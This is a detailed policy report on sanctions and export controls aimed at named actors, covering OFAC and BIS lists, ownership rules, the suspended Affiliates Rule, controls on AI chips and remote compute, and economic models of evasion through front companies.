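# Sanctions and Export Controls on Named Actors: Evasion, Lapse, and the Case of AI Chips and Models

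## How sanctions and export controls are aimed at named actors

A sanction is a restriction on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes on someone abroad to pressure, weaken or censure them. An export control requires sellers to get a licence before certain goods, software or know-how leave the country. Governments can apply either measure to a whole country, but over the past three decades they have increasingly aimed them at named people and organisations. A named-actor control applies to the parties on an official list and leaves their compatriots free to trade. Adding a name to the list is called designation, or listing.

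One concern with naming companies rather than countries is that a listed company can set up another company to buy on its behalf. Governments also have to renew the list, defend it in court and avoid bargaining it away. How well controls on named actors work depends both on preventing this evasion and on maintaining the list.

Two American agencies keep the most relevant lists. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes OFAC as concentrating on the parties to a deal and BIS on the goods. This is broadly right, but BIS also keeps a list of names.

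### Four ways to draw the line

A government can scope a control by item, by country, by end use or by name. American export law uses all four at once. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, the official guide to the Export Administration Regulations, starts from what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (BIS adds a fifth fact, what else the recipient does, to catch people who finance or ship for a weapons project.)

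Imagine a distributor in Texas that wants to send a rack of servers, with advanced AI chips inside, to a data-centre company in Malaysia.

The distributor first checks how the item is classified. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List of technical descriptions, which has specific entries for advanced AI chips. Goods that match no entry, such as the cable ties in the same crate, fall into a residual class called EAR99. An entry alone seldom determines whether a shipment needs a licence, so the distributor also checks a Country Chart, where a cross in the destination's cell means that a licence is required.

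The destination country matters too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related buyers. The strictest country control is an embargo. If the rack were bound for Cuba, its classification would hardly matter, and BIS lets exporters skip that step. As of October 2026, OFAC counts Cuba, Iran, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine (Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk) as under broad sanctions. The May 2026 text of BIS's guide still lists Syria among the embargoed countries, so an exporter has to check both agencies' rules.

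The November rule also contains an end-use control that applies worldwide. The distributor needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. It therefore has to find out who the Malaysian company's customers are. If the company cannot or will not say, the distributor has a red flag to resolve before it ships, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The control also applies after delivery, so a data centre that starts renting computing power to such a customer next year will need authorisation for chips it already has.

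The last check is the buyer's name. BIS's Entity List names foreign parties that may receive controlled US items only under licence. If the Malaysian buyer is on it, the distributor needs a licence, on the usual terms, for everything in the crate, including the cable ties. Redirecting the delivery to Germany would not help, because the restriction applies to the buyer wherever the goods are sent. The firm next door can order the same cable ties freely. So can a firm that the listed buyer registers next week, unless an ownership rule covers it. Such a rule extends a listing to companies that listed parties own, usually by half or more.

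### What happens after a listing

The harshest American listing is OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, the SDN List. It triggers an asset freeze, a ban on moving or dealing with the listed party's property. If the Malaysian buyer were on it, the distributor could not deal with the buyer at all without OFAC's permission, and would have to put any deposit it had taken into a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) gives holders of such property ten business days to report it, and they must report it again every year. The buyer would still own the money, which OFAC describes as frozen, "not seized". The courier must likewise keep a parcel it already holds if a blocked person has an interest in it, but may send it back if the only problem is that it is bound for an embargoed place.

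OFAC can list people for what they have done, for who they are (such as an official or a close relative of someone already blocked), or for acting on behalf of a listed party. The last ground lets it add helpers as it finds them. An entry records the person's known aliases, addresses, birth date and passport number, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets out, because banks have to match entries to customers. US persons, wherever they are, must freeze the assets of listed parties. Foreigners also break the law if they cause a US person to violate sanctions, and under some programmes OFAC can cut a foreign bank off from its US correspondent accounts for dealing with a blocked person.

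The Entity List makes it harder for a company to get American goods, but does not freeze its bank accounts. Under BIS's rule, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is listed. Each entry has its own licence requirement and its own policy for judging applications, and almost none of the usual licence exceptions apply. The common policy is a presumption of denial, which means an exporter may apply but should expect to be refused. In October 2025, for example, BIS listed a firm for illicitly buying drone parts and supplying them to companies affiliated with the Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Its entry in the Federal Register (2025) covers all items subject to the regulations, with a presumption of denial.

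Listing a company by name can add to the restrictions of a country rule, as the case of Megaspeed shows. US authorities had been investigating the cloud company since 2024 over whether it diverted AI chips to China, and they listed it on 23 November 2026, four days after the new rule for Malaysia and its neighbours took effect. That rule only required a licence, but after the listing, licence applications were expected to be refused. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* credits the listing with some practical effect for this reason. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, so anyone who first came under suspicion after that could trade unlisted at least until November 2026. Megaspeed says its business is lawful,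 and Alibaba says the listing of its Singapore subsidiary at the same time was a mistake.

The United Nations Security Council decides whom to list, and member states have to carry out the asset freeze or travel ban under their own law. Drezner (2011) observes in *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* that the Council's sanctions committees had little enforcement power, though they did start to name countries that broke the rules. The European Union writes its lists into regulations that directly bind banks and firms in every member state, usually for a fixed term that the member states must agree to renew.

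### Why governments turned to names

The Security Council imposed economic sanctions twice between 1945 and 1990, and twelve times in the 1990s. The embargo on Iraq soured governments on broad embargoes. It was comprehensive, and from August 1990 it halted the oil sales on which the Iraqi economy depended. According to Drezner, national output fell by roughly half, and the price of a family's monthly food rose 250-fold in five years.

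It is still unclear how many children died as a result. Drezner cites an estimate of 100,000 to 227,000 excess deaths among young children between 1991 and 1998. The epidemiological article *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports two others: 380,000 to 480,000 for 1991–98, which includes the effects of the 1991 war, and no more than 68,000 for 1991–96. The periods differ slightly, but not nearly enough to explain the gap, so no one should rely heavily on any one of these numbers. Sanctions drew political criticism even without an agreed death toll. Baghdad succeeded in shifting the blame to the UN, humanitarian groups questioned the ethics of sanctions as a whole, and two successive Secretaries-General called them blunt.

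The embargo on Iraq was also evaded. MERIP's *Sanctioning Iraq* (2000) describes clandestine trade with most of Iraq's neighbours, which apparently grew in the late 1990s, and members of the regime who moved funds abroad. Evasion is therefore not unique to sanctions on named targets.

Academics were trying to explain why broad embargoes caused so much suffering but put so little pressure on governments. Scholars from quite different schools concluded that such an embargo hurts people with no political weight, while an authoritarian government can give the scarce goods and the smuggling profits to its loyalists. This suggested freezing the loyalists' accounts, banning them from travelling and cutting off their luxury goods, while leaving the general population alone. The Swiss government began a series of expert meetings on financial sanctions at Interlaken in 1998, Germany ran a similar process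 on arms embargoes and travel bans, and Sweden's Stockholm Process produced a report on implementation that reached the Security Council in February 2003, as Uppsala University's *UN Sanctions against Iraq* recounts. Targeted sanctions were already in use before these meetings began. Every new UN case after 1994 was targeted, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Getting Smarter About Sanctions* (2012), and the United States imposed sanctions on Colombian drug traffickers in 1995.

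Drezner argues that targeted sanctions solved a problem for the governments imposing them, because the United States and Britain could keep using sanctions while Russia, China and France could vote for them without losing valuable trade. But he found no systematic evidence that targets conceded more under them.

### Avoidance, evasion and lapse

A listed company can sometimes get what it wants legally through avoidance, which means arranging a deal so that the rule does not apply to it. Before November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent computing time on them in data centres abroad, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, and no chip had to enter China. However, BIS now maintains that an older rule already covered some of these arrangements, for instance where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. According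 to Holland & Knight, BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

Evasion means breaking the rule, usually while concealing it. The standard method is to use a front company, an unlisted company that secretly deals on behalf of a listed actor. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 26 Entities*, BIS listed some of the 26 for acting as fronts and buying agents for a company already on the list. A related offence is diversion, in which a lawfully exported item passes to a user or a use that the licence rules forbid.

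The same purchase can be either avoidance or evasion. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but not its subsidiaries. In March 2025 it added six of them, including some that had been used to get around the parent's listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. In the meantime, a subsidiary that bought chips for its own use was avoiding the control, as far as the Entity List went, but one that bought them for Inspur was evading it. An exporter would have had trouble telling the two apart from the order form.

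A measure can lapse without any action by its target. It lapses when it ends or loses its force through expiry, annulment, a bargain or neglect, while the reason for it may still stand. American export controls rested for years on a 1979 statute that was never permanent. When it lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force by executive order under emergency powers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Without those orders, the rules would have lost their legal basis because Congress had not renewed the statute, regardless of what the listed parties did. Removal for cause is not a failure of this kind, because the reason for the measure no longer applies. BIS may delete an entity that has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, and OFAC delists people who have changed their behaviour or died.

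### What counts as holding up

Whether a listing works depends on what it was for. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo, 2023), a study of sanctions on organised crime, distinguishes listings that aim to coerce (make the actor behave differently), to constrain (make the activity harder) and to signal (show an audience that someone has broken a norm). Freezing al-Qaeda's bank accounts, for example, was meant to deprive it of money, not to reform it. The study rightly criticises politicians for promising to defeat drug trafficking outright, a standard that no listing can meet.

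Signalling is mostly done on the day of the announcement. For the rest, four tests are useful:

- the measure denies the actor the money or goods;
- it raises the actor's costs, even if the actor still gets them;
- it changes the actor's conduct;
- it lasts as long as its reason does.

A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. The Iraq embargo did well on denial of weapons. The Fourth Freedom Forum's *Smart Sanctions* credits it with constraining Iraq's military and frustrating its attempts to rebuild weapons of mass destruction. Its costs were ruinous. The record on conduct is mixed, since Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years but, by Drezner's reckoning, eventually made at least moderate concessions. The embargo was also losing the support of Iraq's neighbours before disarmament was finished, which is how a measure starts to fail the last test.

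The SDN List and the Entity List are both blocklists. Anyone not listed may trade, subject to the ownership, item, country and end-use rules, though OFAC refuses to certify that anyone is unlisted or to publish a "safe list". With an allowlist, the government names approved recipients and refuses everyone else, or at least makes them apply for a licence. The November 2026 chip rule uses two allowlists, one for buyers in the United Arab Emirates and one for the companies that design advanced chips.

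The difference between a blocklist and an allowlist matters most for a front company. Under a blocklist, it can buy from the day it is registered until the government discovers it, whereas an allowlist requires it to win approval first. That requirement also burdens honest newcomers. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two categories of accepted designer, so those without approval under the other faced immediate disruption. Approval does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, but that status came from a private company and did not establish where the chips went.

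## Ownership rules: which companies count as the named actor

When BIS listed Inspur in 2023 without its subsidiaries, the subsidiaries could keep buying because BIS applies what it calls the "legally distinct" standard. A listing covers the listed company and any part of it that has no separate legal existence, such as a branch that trades under another name. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, even if the parent owns every share, so it stays outside the listing until BIS lists it too.

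The standard is even narrower across borders. In an example BIS gives in the Federal Register (2025), a company listed under China has a sales office in Malaysia. Although the office is part of the same company, the listing did not cover it unless BIS had also listed the office or there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide. The Texan distributor would therefore need a licence to send a listed Malaysian buyer's order to a warehouse in Germany, but might not need one to fill an order from that buyer's own German office.

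BIS admits that this invited abuse. A listed company could set up a new company abroad and deceive exporters into supplying it, and BIS had to keep publishing rules to add the affiliates it found. The standard's one large merit is that exporters can apply it by looking up the customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined list of restricted parties. If the name is absent and nothing else looks odd, they can ship.

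### OFAC's 50 percent rule

OFAC instead used property law to settle the question. An asset freeze covers any interest that a listed person has in property. In February 2008, according to the law firm White & Case, OFAC announced that it would presume a listed person has such an interest in any company he owns at least half of. The current version, OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property and Interests in Property Are Blocked* (2014), treats the company itself as a blocked person, whether or not OFAC has listed it.

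If X is on the SDN List and owns 50% of company A, then A is blocked. Exactly half is enough, so if X and an unsanctioned partner split a joint venture evenly, the whole venture is blocked, including the partner's half.

The stakes of several listed owners count together. If one listed person owns 30% of a company and another owns 20%, the company is blocked because their stakes total 50%. Until 13 August 2014, OFAC informally told companies that they did not have to add up such stakes, so two listed partners could each own 49% of a company without it being blocked.

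Indirect ownership can block a company even when the blocked person's economic share of it is well below 50%. In OFAC's example, blocked person X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B. X's stake makes A blocked, so A's whole stake in B counts as blocked, and B is blocked too, even though X's economic share of B is only 25%. With 50% ownership at every link, a company four steps below X is still blocked, although X's economic share of it is only 6.25%.

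If X instead owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B, then B is not blocked, because A is not. Yet X's economic share of B is 49%, almost twice its share in OFAC's example. A compliance officer who multiplied the ownership percentages down the chain would correctly clear B here, but would wrongly clear B in OFAC's example.

The correct method starts from the listed names and works outwards. A company is blocked if listed persons and already blocked companies together hold 50% or more of it, and its own holdings then count in full. This process repeats until a round adds no new company. For example, if a listed person X owns 50% of A and 20% of C, and A owns another 30% of C, then A is blocked and its full 30% counts. C is therefore blocked at exactly 50%, though X's economic share of it is 35%.

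Control alone does not trigger the rule. If X owns 49% of A, appoints its whole board and runs its daily operations, A is still not blocked automatically. OFAC advises caution with such companies because it may list them later or take enforcement action. It also reminds US persons that they may not deal with X himself through an intermediary. A few programmes also cover companies on the basis of control, as those for Cuba and Sudan did in 2014.

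### The EU and UK add control

The European Union and the United Kingdom freeze the assets of companies that a listed person controls, as well as those the person owns. Under regulation 7 of the UK's 2019 Russia sanctions regulations, a company counts if the person holds more than half of its shares or votes, or can appoint or remove most of its board. It also counts if one could reasonably expect the person to get their way in most of its affairs, or in significant respects, by whatever means. The Council of the EU's guidance to member states sets the ownership threshold at half or more and lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board or to exercise a dominant influence.

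A listed person who owns 49% of a company and picks its board brings the company under the British freeze and, normally, the EU one, while American rules only call for caution in dealing with it. The British test is looser in other ways. It requires a stake of "more than half", so a half share in a joint venture is not enough. British guidance also does not simply add together the stakes of separate listed owners unless, for instance, they have a joint arrangement. If listed owners X and Y hold 30% and 20% of company A, A would be blocked under American rules but quite possibly not under British ones.

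A control test is harder to evade but much harder to apply. The bank or exporter has to find shareholder agreements, voting rights and informal influence, and then make a judgement that a court may not share. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal in London remarked that the British wording might well mean that Vladimir Putin, who is listed, controls every company in Russia. Soon afterwards, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil* (2023), a High Court judge read the test more narrowly, as concerned with influence that someone already has. A bank can comply with either reading, but it needs to know which one applies before it releases a payment.

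Applying an ownership test requires knowing who owns a company and how much of it they own. OpenSanctions (2025), a company that compiles sanctions data, describes a sanctioned Russian holding company for which the state register listed two owners in January 2022. The register still shows that two ownership records exist, but since December 2024 they have been marked "restricted" and their contents withheld. Russia can thus hide the facts on which the American 50 percent rule depends. Screening can also be too broad. Until August 2026 OpenSanctions used a single tag for anyone or anything connected to a listed person, including his employer, his spouse, a company he directed, and a subsidiary several layers below him. A bank that refused everyone with that tag would have turned away customers the rule does not cover. *Down the ownership chain* (OpenSanctions, 2026) explains how the company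 now separates ownership from other connections.

BIS's chip rule of November 2026 instead classifies the customers of data centres by headquarters, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS adopted OFAC's ownership test for its own lists. Its Affiliates Rule extends a listing to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly, alone or together. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

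The rule covers affiliates of companies on the Entity List, of those on a separate BIS list of military end users, and of people on the SDN List under certain programmes, such as those on terrorism and Russia. It also makes a listing apply in every foreign country, so it covers the Malaysian sales office. Some manufacturers outside the United States are affected too. American export law already covers certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology when they are bound for particular listed companies, and it would now also cover those goods when they are bound for the companies' affiliates. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names firms whose end-use checks it could not complete for reasons beyond its control.

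If the owners are subject to different restrictions, the strictest apply. In BIS's worked example, exporters need a licence to sell anything to Company A, and their applications will probably be refused. For Company B, they need a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and BIS decides applications case by case. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Their combined 50% brings C under the rule, and A's restrictions apply because they are stricter. They would still apply if A owned 15% and B owned 35%. Company D, which is half owned by C, is subject to the same restrictions. If A owned only 15% of C, its economic share of D would be 7.5%, but an exporter would still need a licence to sell D anything, even cable ties.

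Licence exceptions follow the same principle. The Belarusian chipmaker Integral is on the Entity List, but exporters can use a narrow exception for some dealings with it because of its involvement in the International Space Station. The exception can also cover a company that Integral owns, unless the owners that make the company subject to the rule include another listed firm without such an exception.

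BIS also added Red Flag 29 to its list of warning signs, for cases where an exporter cannot find out who owns a customer. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it must apply for a licence whenever an export to the listed owner would require one, unless an exception is available. The application must name the listed owner and explain how the exporter tried to establish the percentage and why it failed. If BIS then finds that the stake is below half, it returns the application and says that no licence is necessary. A customer is therefore treated as covered when the size of the listed party's stake is unknown. This seems right, because the customer is often the only party that can disclose it.

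Liability is strict, so an exporter cannot avoid it by not asking who owns a customer. A company that ships to a covered affiliate without a licence has broken the rule even if it did not know who the owners were. BIS takes that ignorance into account only when it sets the penalty.

The rule does not apply to US companies, even those that a listed company owns outright. An American subsidiary could buy a server in the United States without a licence under this rule, though it would need one to send the server to its listed parent. BIS can also exempt an affiliate that poses no significant diversion risk, and the affiliate can request this. But an exemption modifies the parent's entry, which under BIS's procedures requires a unanimous committee vote, while adding a name requires only a majority.

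BIS expected the rule to bring in 245 more licence applications and 35 more appeals each year. It estimates about half an hour per application and 15 hours per appeal, which adds up to about 645 hours of paperwork worldwide, less than half of one employee's working year. The larger burden is the checks that end without an application. Once the Affiliates Rule takes effect, exporters also have to trace a customer's owners because, as BIS acknowledges, a clean result from the Consolidated Screening List no longer settles whether the customer is restricted. BIS says exporters should already be doing this for OFAC and that commercial screening services can help. That is a fair answer for a multinational with a sanctions department, but less reassuring for a small exporter whose customer is privately held, the case in which BIS expects the work to take longest.

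### Suspended in a trade deal

The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days. On 30 October 2025 the United States and China agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, Washington suspended the rule and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* dates those restrictions to 9 October, ten days after the American rule. China was also to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. According to National Law Review, this effectively removed certain controls in place since 2023.

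BIS's notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the whole rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and provided for its automatic return the next day. The suspension was not confined to Chinese companies. It covers the affiliates of listed parties everywhere, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, so a bargain over Chinese minerals also took BIS's ownership rule off the subsidiaries of listed Russian and Iranian firms. (OFAC's rule still applies to those whose owners are on the SDN List.)

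The rule did not return automatically when the first suspension was due to end, on 9 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced in late September that the truce would run for another two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which took effect on 9 November, moved the end of the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS has given no substantive reason for the extension. In late November National Law Review expected the rule to return on 10 January unless BIS acted again, and to remain a bargaining tool either way.

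Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do during the suspension. Crowell & Moring tell clients that the duty under Red Flag 29 still applies. That seems to conflict with BIS's notices, both of which suspend the changes to part 732 of the regulations, which contains Red Flag 29. Exporters still have their older duties to investigate suspicious customers, and they still need a licence if they know that an unlisted subsidiary is buying for its listed parent. But under the text of the notices, an exporter that cannot establish how much of a company a listed firm owns does not currently need a licence for that reason alone.

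In 2025 BIS found, after consulting four other departments, that the legally distinct standard was "not sufficient" to protect national security. BIS has not withdrawn that finding, but the standard is back in use. This is an unusually clear case of lapse by bargain, because both governments have tied the control's return to the date a truce expires. The rule's six weeks in force provided little evidence of how well it works, because BIS suspended it while a temporary licence still exempted many transactions with affiliates in partner countries and with joint ventures involving companies from those countries. That licence was due to expire around the end of November (the notice gives both 28 November and 1 December).

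### Stakes cut to just under half

Any fixed ownership threshold gives owners a reason to move their stakes to the other side of it. OFAC's rule has been in use long enough to show how they do it.

The best-documented case is Viktor Vekselberg, a Russian billionaire whom OFAC listed in April 2018 together with his holding company, Renova. *Divestments of Companies Owned by Sanctioned Russian Billionaire* (2019), which the sanctions-data company Kharon compiled from corporate records, traces his holdings over the next year or so. His stake in the metalworks KUZOCM fell from 89.45% to 49.45%, and his companies reduced their stake in the property developer KORTROS from 74.9% to 49%.

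Much of what Vekselberg gave up went to people he knew. ComplexProm, a little-known consulting firm, acquired about a quarter of KORTROS and shares in KUZOCM. ComplexProm's managers were current and former Renova executives, and it shared an address with Renova. If it was holding the KORTROS shares on Vekselberg's behalf, his true stake had hardly changed. Kharon does not claim to have proved that ComplexProm was holding them for him, and ComplexProm does not disclose its owners.

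Selling a majority stake in the Czech metals refiner SAFINA ended most of the damage the 50 percent rule had done to the company. Several Czech banks had closed SAFINA's accounts after Vekselberg's listing, although OFAC had not listed SAFINA itself. In March 2019 a Russian company founded nine months earlier bought the stake. The buyer's sole owner had held senior posts at Renova companies for about a decade. SAFINA then announced that it had "automatically dropped out of the sanctions regime" and was back on normal terms with its banks.

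A company that OFAC has listed by name stays sanctioned until OFAC agrees to remove it, even if its listed owner cuts his stake below half. Oleg Deripaska, whom OFAC listed on the same day as Vekselberg, owned 70% of the energy and metals group En+, which OFAC had also listed. In the negotiated settlement that JD Supra describes, Deripaska cut his stake to 44.95%, and American and British citizens were to fill half of the board. OFAC could therefore negotiate over control of the company, which is not part of its automatic ownership rule.

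These cases show that the manoeuvre happens, but not how often. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, has called it popular. A proper test would count stakes just below and just above 50%, before and after listings, and compare them with the stakes of similar unlisted owners. A sudden increase in 49% stakes among listed owners alone would be good evidence that the manoeuvre is common. The best-known statistical work on oligarchs' companies is broader. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Jinhwan Kim and his colleagues found 71 oligarch-controlled companies still operating through about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. According to the University of Mannheim's *Updated Working Paper*, these networks stayed largely stable under sanctions, with some restructuring through tax havens. This could be because owners rearranged their holdings to escape the rule, or because the affiliates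 never needed American banks or goods.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that a transfer does not end a listed person's interest in property if it only conceals that interest. Warning signs include a sale to a relative or associate, a price that no stranger would have accepted, a date close to the listing, and a former owner who is still involved in the property. Several of Vekselberg's sales would have shown at least one of these signs. OFAC also refuses to recognise any unauthorised transfer of blocked property that is in the United States or in the hands of a US person, so such transfers can only work for assets elsewhere.

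One of its examples is Vladimir Potanin, a Russian oligarch who moved a Cypriot company into four Liechtenstein foundations, each benefiting one of his minor children. On paper, he no longer owned any of it. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest, stopped the foundations' money from passing through American banks, and in June 2024 listed the company and all four foundations, saying that he controlled them.

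Critics say that this in effect introduces a control test. The law firm Davis Polk observes that neither the new guidance nor the cases behind it refer to evidence that the listed person secretly kept an ownership interest. They rely on the fact that he supplied the money and could influence decisions through intermediaries, and OFAC has not reconciled this with its statements that the 50 percent rule concerns ownership alone. The objection has force because companies have built their screening on those statements. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, almost $216 million for managing an investment for the listed oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. According to Mondaq, the firm had a legal opinion that the entity making the investment was not blocked. But its senior managers had dealt with Kerimov in person before his listing, as the law firm King & Spalding recounts,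 and OFAC found that they knew his nephew was acting for him afterwards.

OFAC could prove that much because the managers had met the man. An exporter with a new customer usually sees only a register entry. If the listed owner has put the shares in the name of someone the exporter doesn't know, the exporter may find no listed ownership to count. An ownership rule still makes evasion harder, because a listed company can't avoid the restrictions just by registering a subsidiary and keeping every share. It has to put the shares in the name of someone it trusts not to keep them.

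## When evasion pays: what models of enforcement predict

Under an ownership rule, a listed company that wants to use a front must put it in someone else's name. Whether the front is still worth the trouble depends on a fairly simple calculation, and the supplier who sells to it makes a similar one.

In models of inspection, the evader's expected payoff is the profit from breaking the rule minus the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019), that chance rises with the inspector's budget but never reaches certainty, because no search is perfect. For a blocklist, the model must also account for how long a front company can trade before the government lists it.

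### What a front company costs and earns

A front pays for itself if:

monthly gain × months before listing > set-up cost + expected penalty

Here is an illustration with invented figures. A listed company gains $200,000 a month by buying through a front. Setting up the front costs $150,000, which covers registration, an office, a bank account and a director willing to lend his name. Customs officers also have a 10% chance of seizing a $1 million shipment, so the expected penalty is $100,000. The company recovers the combined $250,000 in five or six weeks. If the government takes a year to list the front, the company ends up $2.15 million ahead on average.

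The result changes with the time to listing and the set-up cost:

| Months before listing | Set-up cost $150,000 | Set-up cost $1 million | Set-up cost $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$50,000 | −$900,000 | −$2.9 million |
| 3 | $350,000 | −$500,000 | −$2.5 million |
| 12 | $2.15 million | $1.3 million | −$0.7 million |
| 24 | $4.55 million | $3.7 million | $1.7 million |

Faster listing takes away most of the profit from a cheap front, but the government would have to act within weeks to make the front a bad investment. Raising the set-up cost can do more, since a $3 million front loses money unless it survives for nearly 16 months. Ownership rules raise that cost, because the outsider who holds the shares presumably wants to be paid.

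The few dates available suggest that governments are slow to list companies. BIS took about two years to list six of Inspur's subsidiaries, and roughly two to three years to list Megaspeed after investigators took an interest in it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and may not be a front. Even the most expensive front in the table makes a profit if it lasts two years.

A listed company can also have its next front ready before it loses the current one. If it uses the cheap front and a year passes between listings, its costs average about $21,000 a month, roughly a tenth of what it gains. Listing then works like a tax on evasion, meeting the test of raising the actor's costs but not the test of denying it the goods.

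The expected penalty is probably the hardest part for a government to increase. An American fine does little to deter a front company that has no American assets and that its owner plans to abandon anyway. The company mainly risks losing goods in transit and any money that passes through American banks.

### What the supplier risks

Suppliers often have more to lose. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater, for each violation. According to Stanford University's *Export Controls*, the emergency-powers law that OFAC relies on also caps civil fines at twice the transaction's value, so the maximum for a sanctions violation is similar.

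Suppose a supplier makes an illegal sale worth $10 million at a 40% margin. It gains $4 million, and the largest possible fine is $20 million. The fine alone deters the sale only if the chance of detection exceeds 4/20, or 20%. More generally, when the largest possible fine is twice the value of the sale, the chance of detection has to exceed half the margin.

Even that assumes BIS imposes the maximum fine, which Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* calls uncommon. If the supplier expects a fine equal to the value of the sale, the threshold doubles to 40%. But if the supplier could sell the same goods lawfully at a 30% margin, breaking the law would earn it only $1 million more, and a 5% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to deter it.

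Small sales are different because the flat amount sets the maximum fine. BIS's *Penalties* page lists that amount as $374,474 since January 2025, adjusted for inflation. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two companies on the Entity List. There were 18 violations, averaging about $22,000 each. At a 40% margin, each sale would have earned less than $9,000, and the maximum fine was more than forty times that, so at a detection rate of 2.4% the expected fine would have exceeded the profit. The manufacturer may not have done this calculation, or may have thought detection very unlikely.

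David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that present fines are too low to deter. He said the arms-export law, by contrast, allows about $1.2 million per transaction. The comparison supports his case only for sales under about $600,000, because the present ceiling for larger sales, twice the transaction's value, already exceeds $1.2 million. A bill in Congress and a Senate version would make more difference to large sales by raising the ceiling to four times the transaction's value. For the supplier with a 40% margin, the threshold would fall to 10%. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) describes the legislation as pending.

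The other way to deter the supplier is to catch more illegal sales. The present detection rate is unknown because no one knows how many such sales go unnoticed. BIS made 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had shipped, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Congress to increase the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. If detection rose in step with staff, a 9% chance of being caught would become about 20%. Normally one would expect the extra investigators to find less than the first ones did, but Kessler says his officials already have more leads than they can handle.

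The 20% figure is for a single sale. If a supplier sells to the same front ten times, and each sale has a 5% chance of detection, BIS has about a 40% chance of detecting at least one. If one detection leads investigators to go through the supplier's books and fine it for all ten sales, the expected fine is about twice the total profit, so repeat sales are riskier than the single-sale calculation suggests.

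### What the fine leaves out

A supplier who breaks the law wilfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. The prison term matters because the person who arranges a sale may earn a commission while shareholders pay any fine. After a conviction, the court also orders forfeiture of the gross proceeds. In the $10 million example, forfeiture raises the possible loss from $20 million to $30 million and lowers the threshold from 20% to about 13%, if every detection leads to conviction.

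For an established exporter, losing the right to export may be worse than any of the fines. BIS can impose an export ban as a civil penalty. After a criminal conviction, it can ban the exporter for up to ten years and extend the ban to connected people and companies. Suppose a ban would cost the exporter in the example $100 million in lawful profits. Its possible loss, excluding forfeiture, would then be $120 million, and a 3.3% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. Customers and banks may also leave after a public settlement, though that loss is harder to estimate.

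Now suppose a reseller makes the same sale, but it does no other business and BIS could collect only $5 million from it. A $20 million fine would take at most $5 million from the reseller, so the fine deters it only if the chance of detection exceeds 80%. Doubling the legal maximum would not change this. The threat of prison might deter the owner if he lives somewhere that would arrest him. One would therefore expect a listed buyer to avoid large manufacturers and deal with small resellers.

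### Steady supplies and single purchases

How much a late listing achieves depends on how often the buyer needs the goods. A drone factory needs engines every month, so even a listing that comes after a year stops the next delivery. If BIS lists each front company after a year and the factory takes two months to replace it, the factory has engines for 12 months out of every 14. If listing and replacement each take three months, it has engines only half the time.

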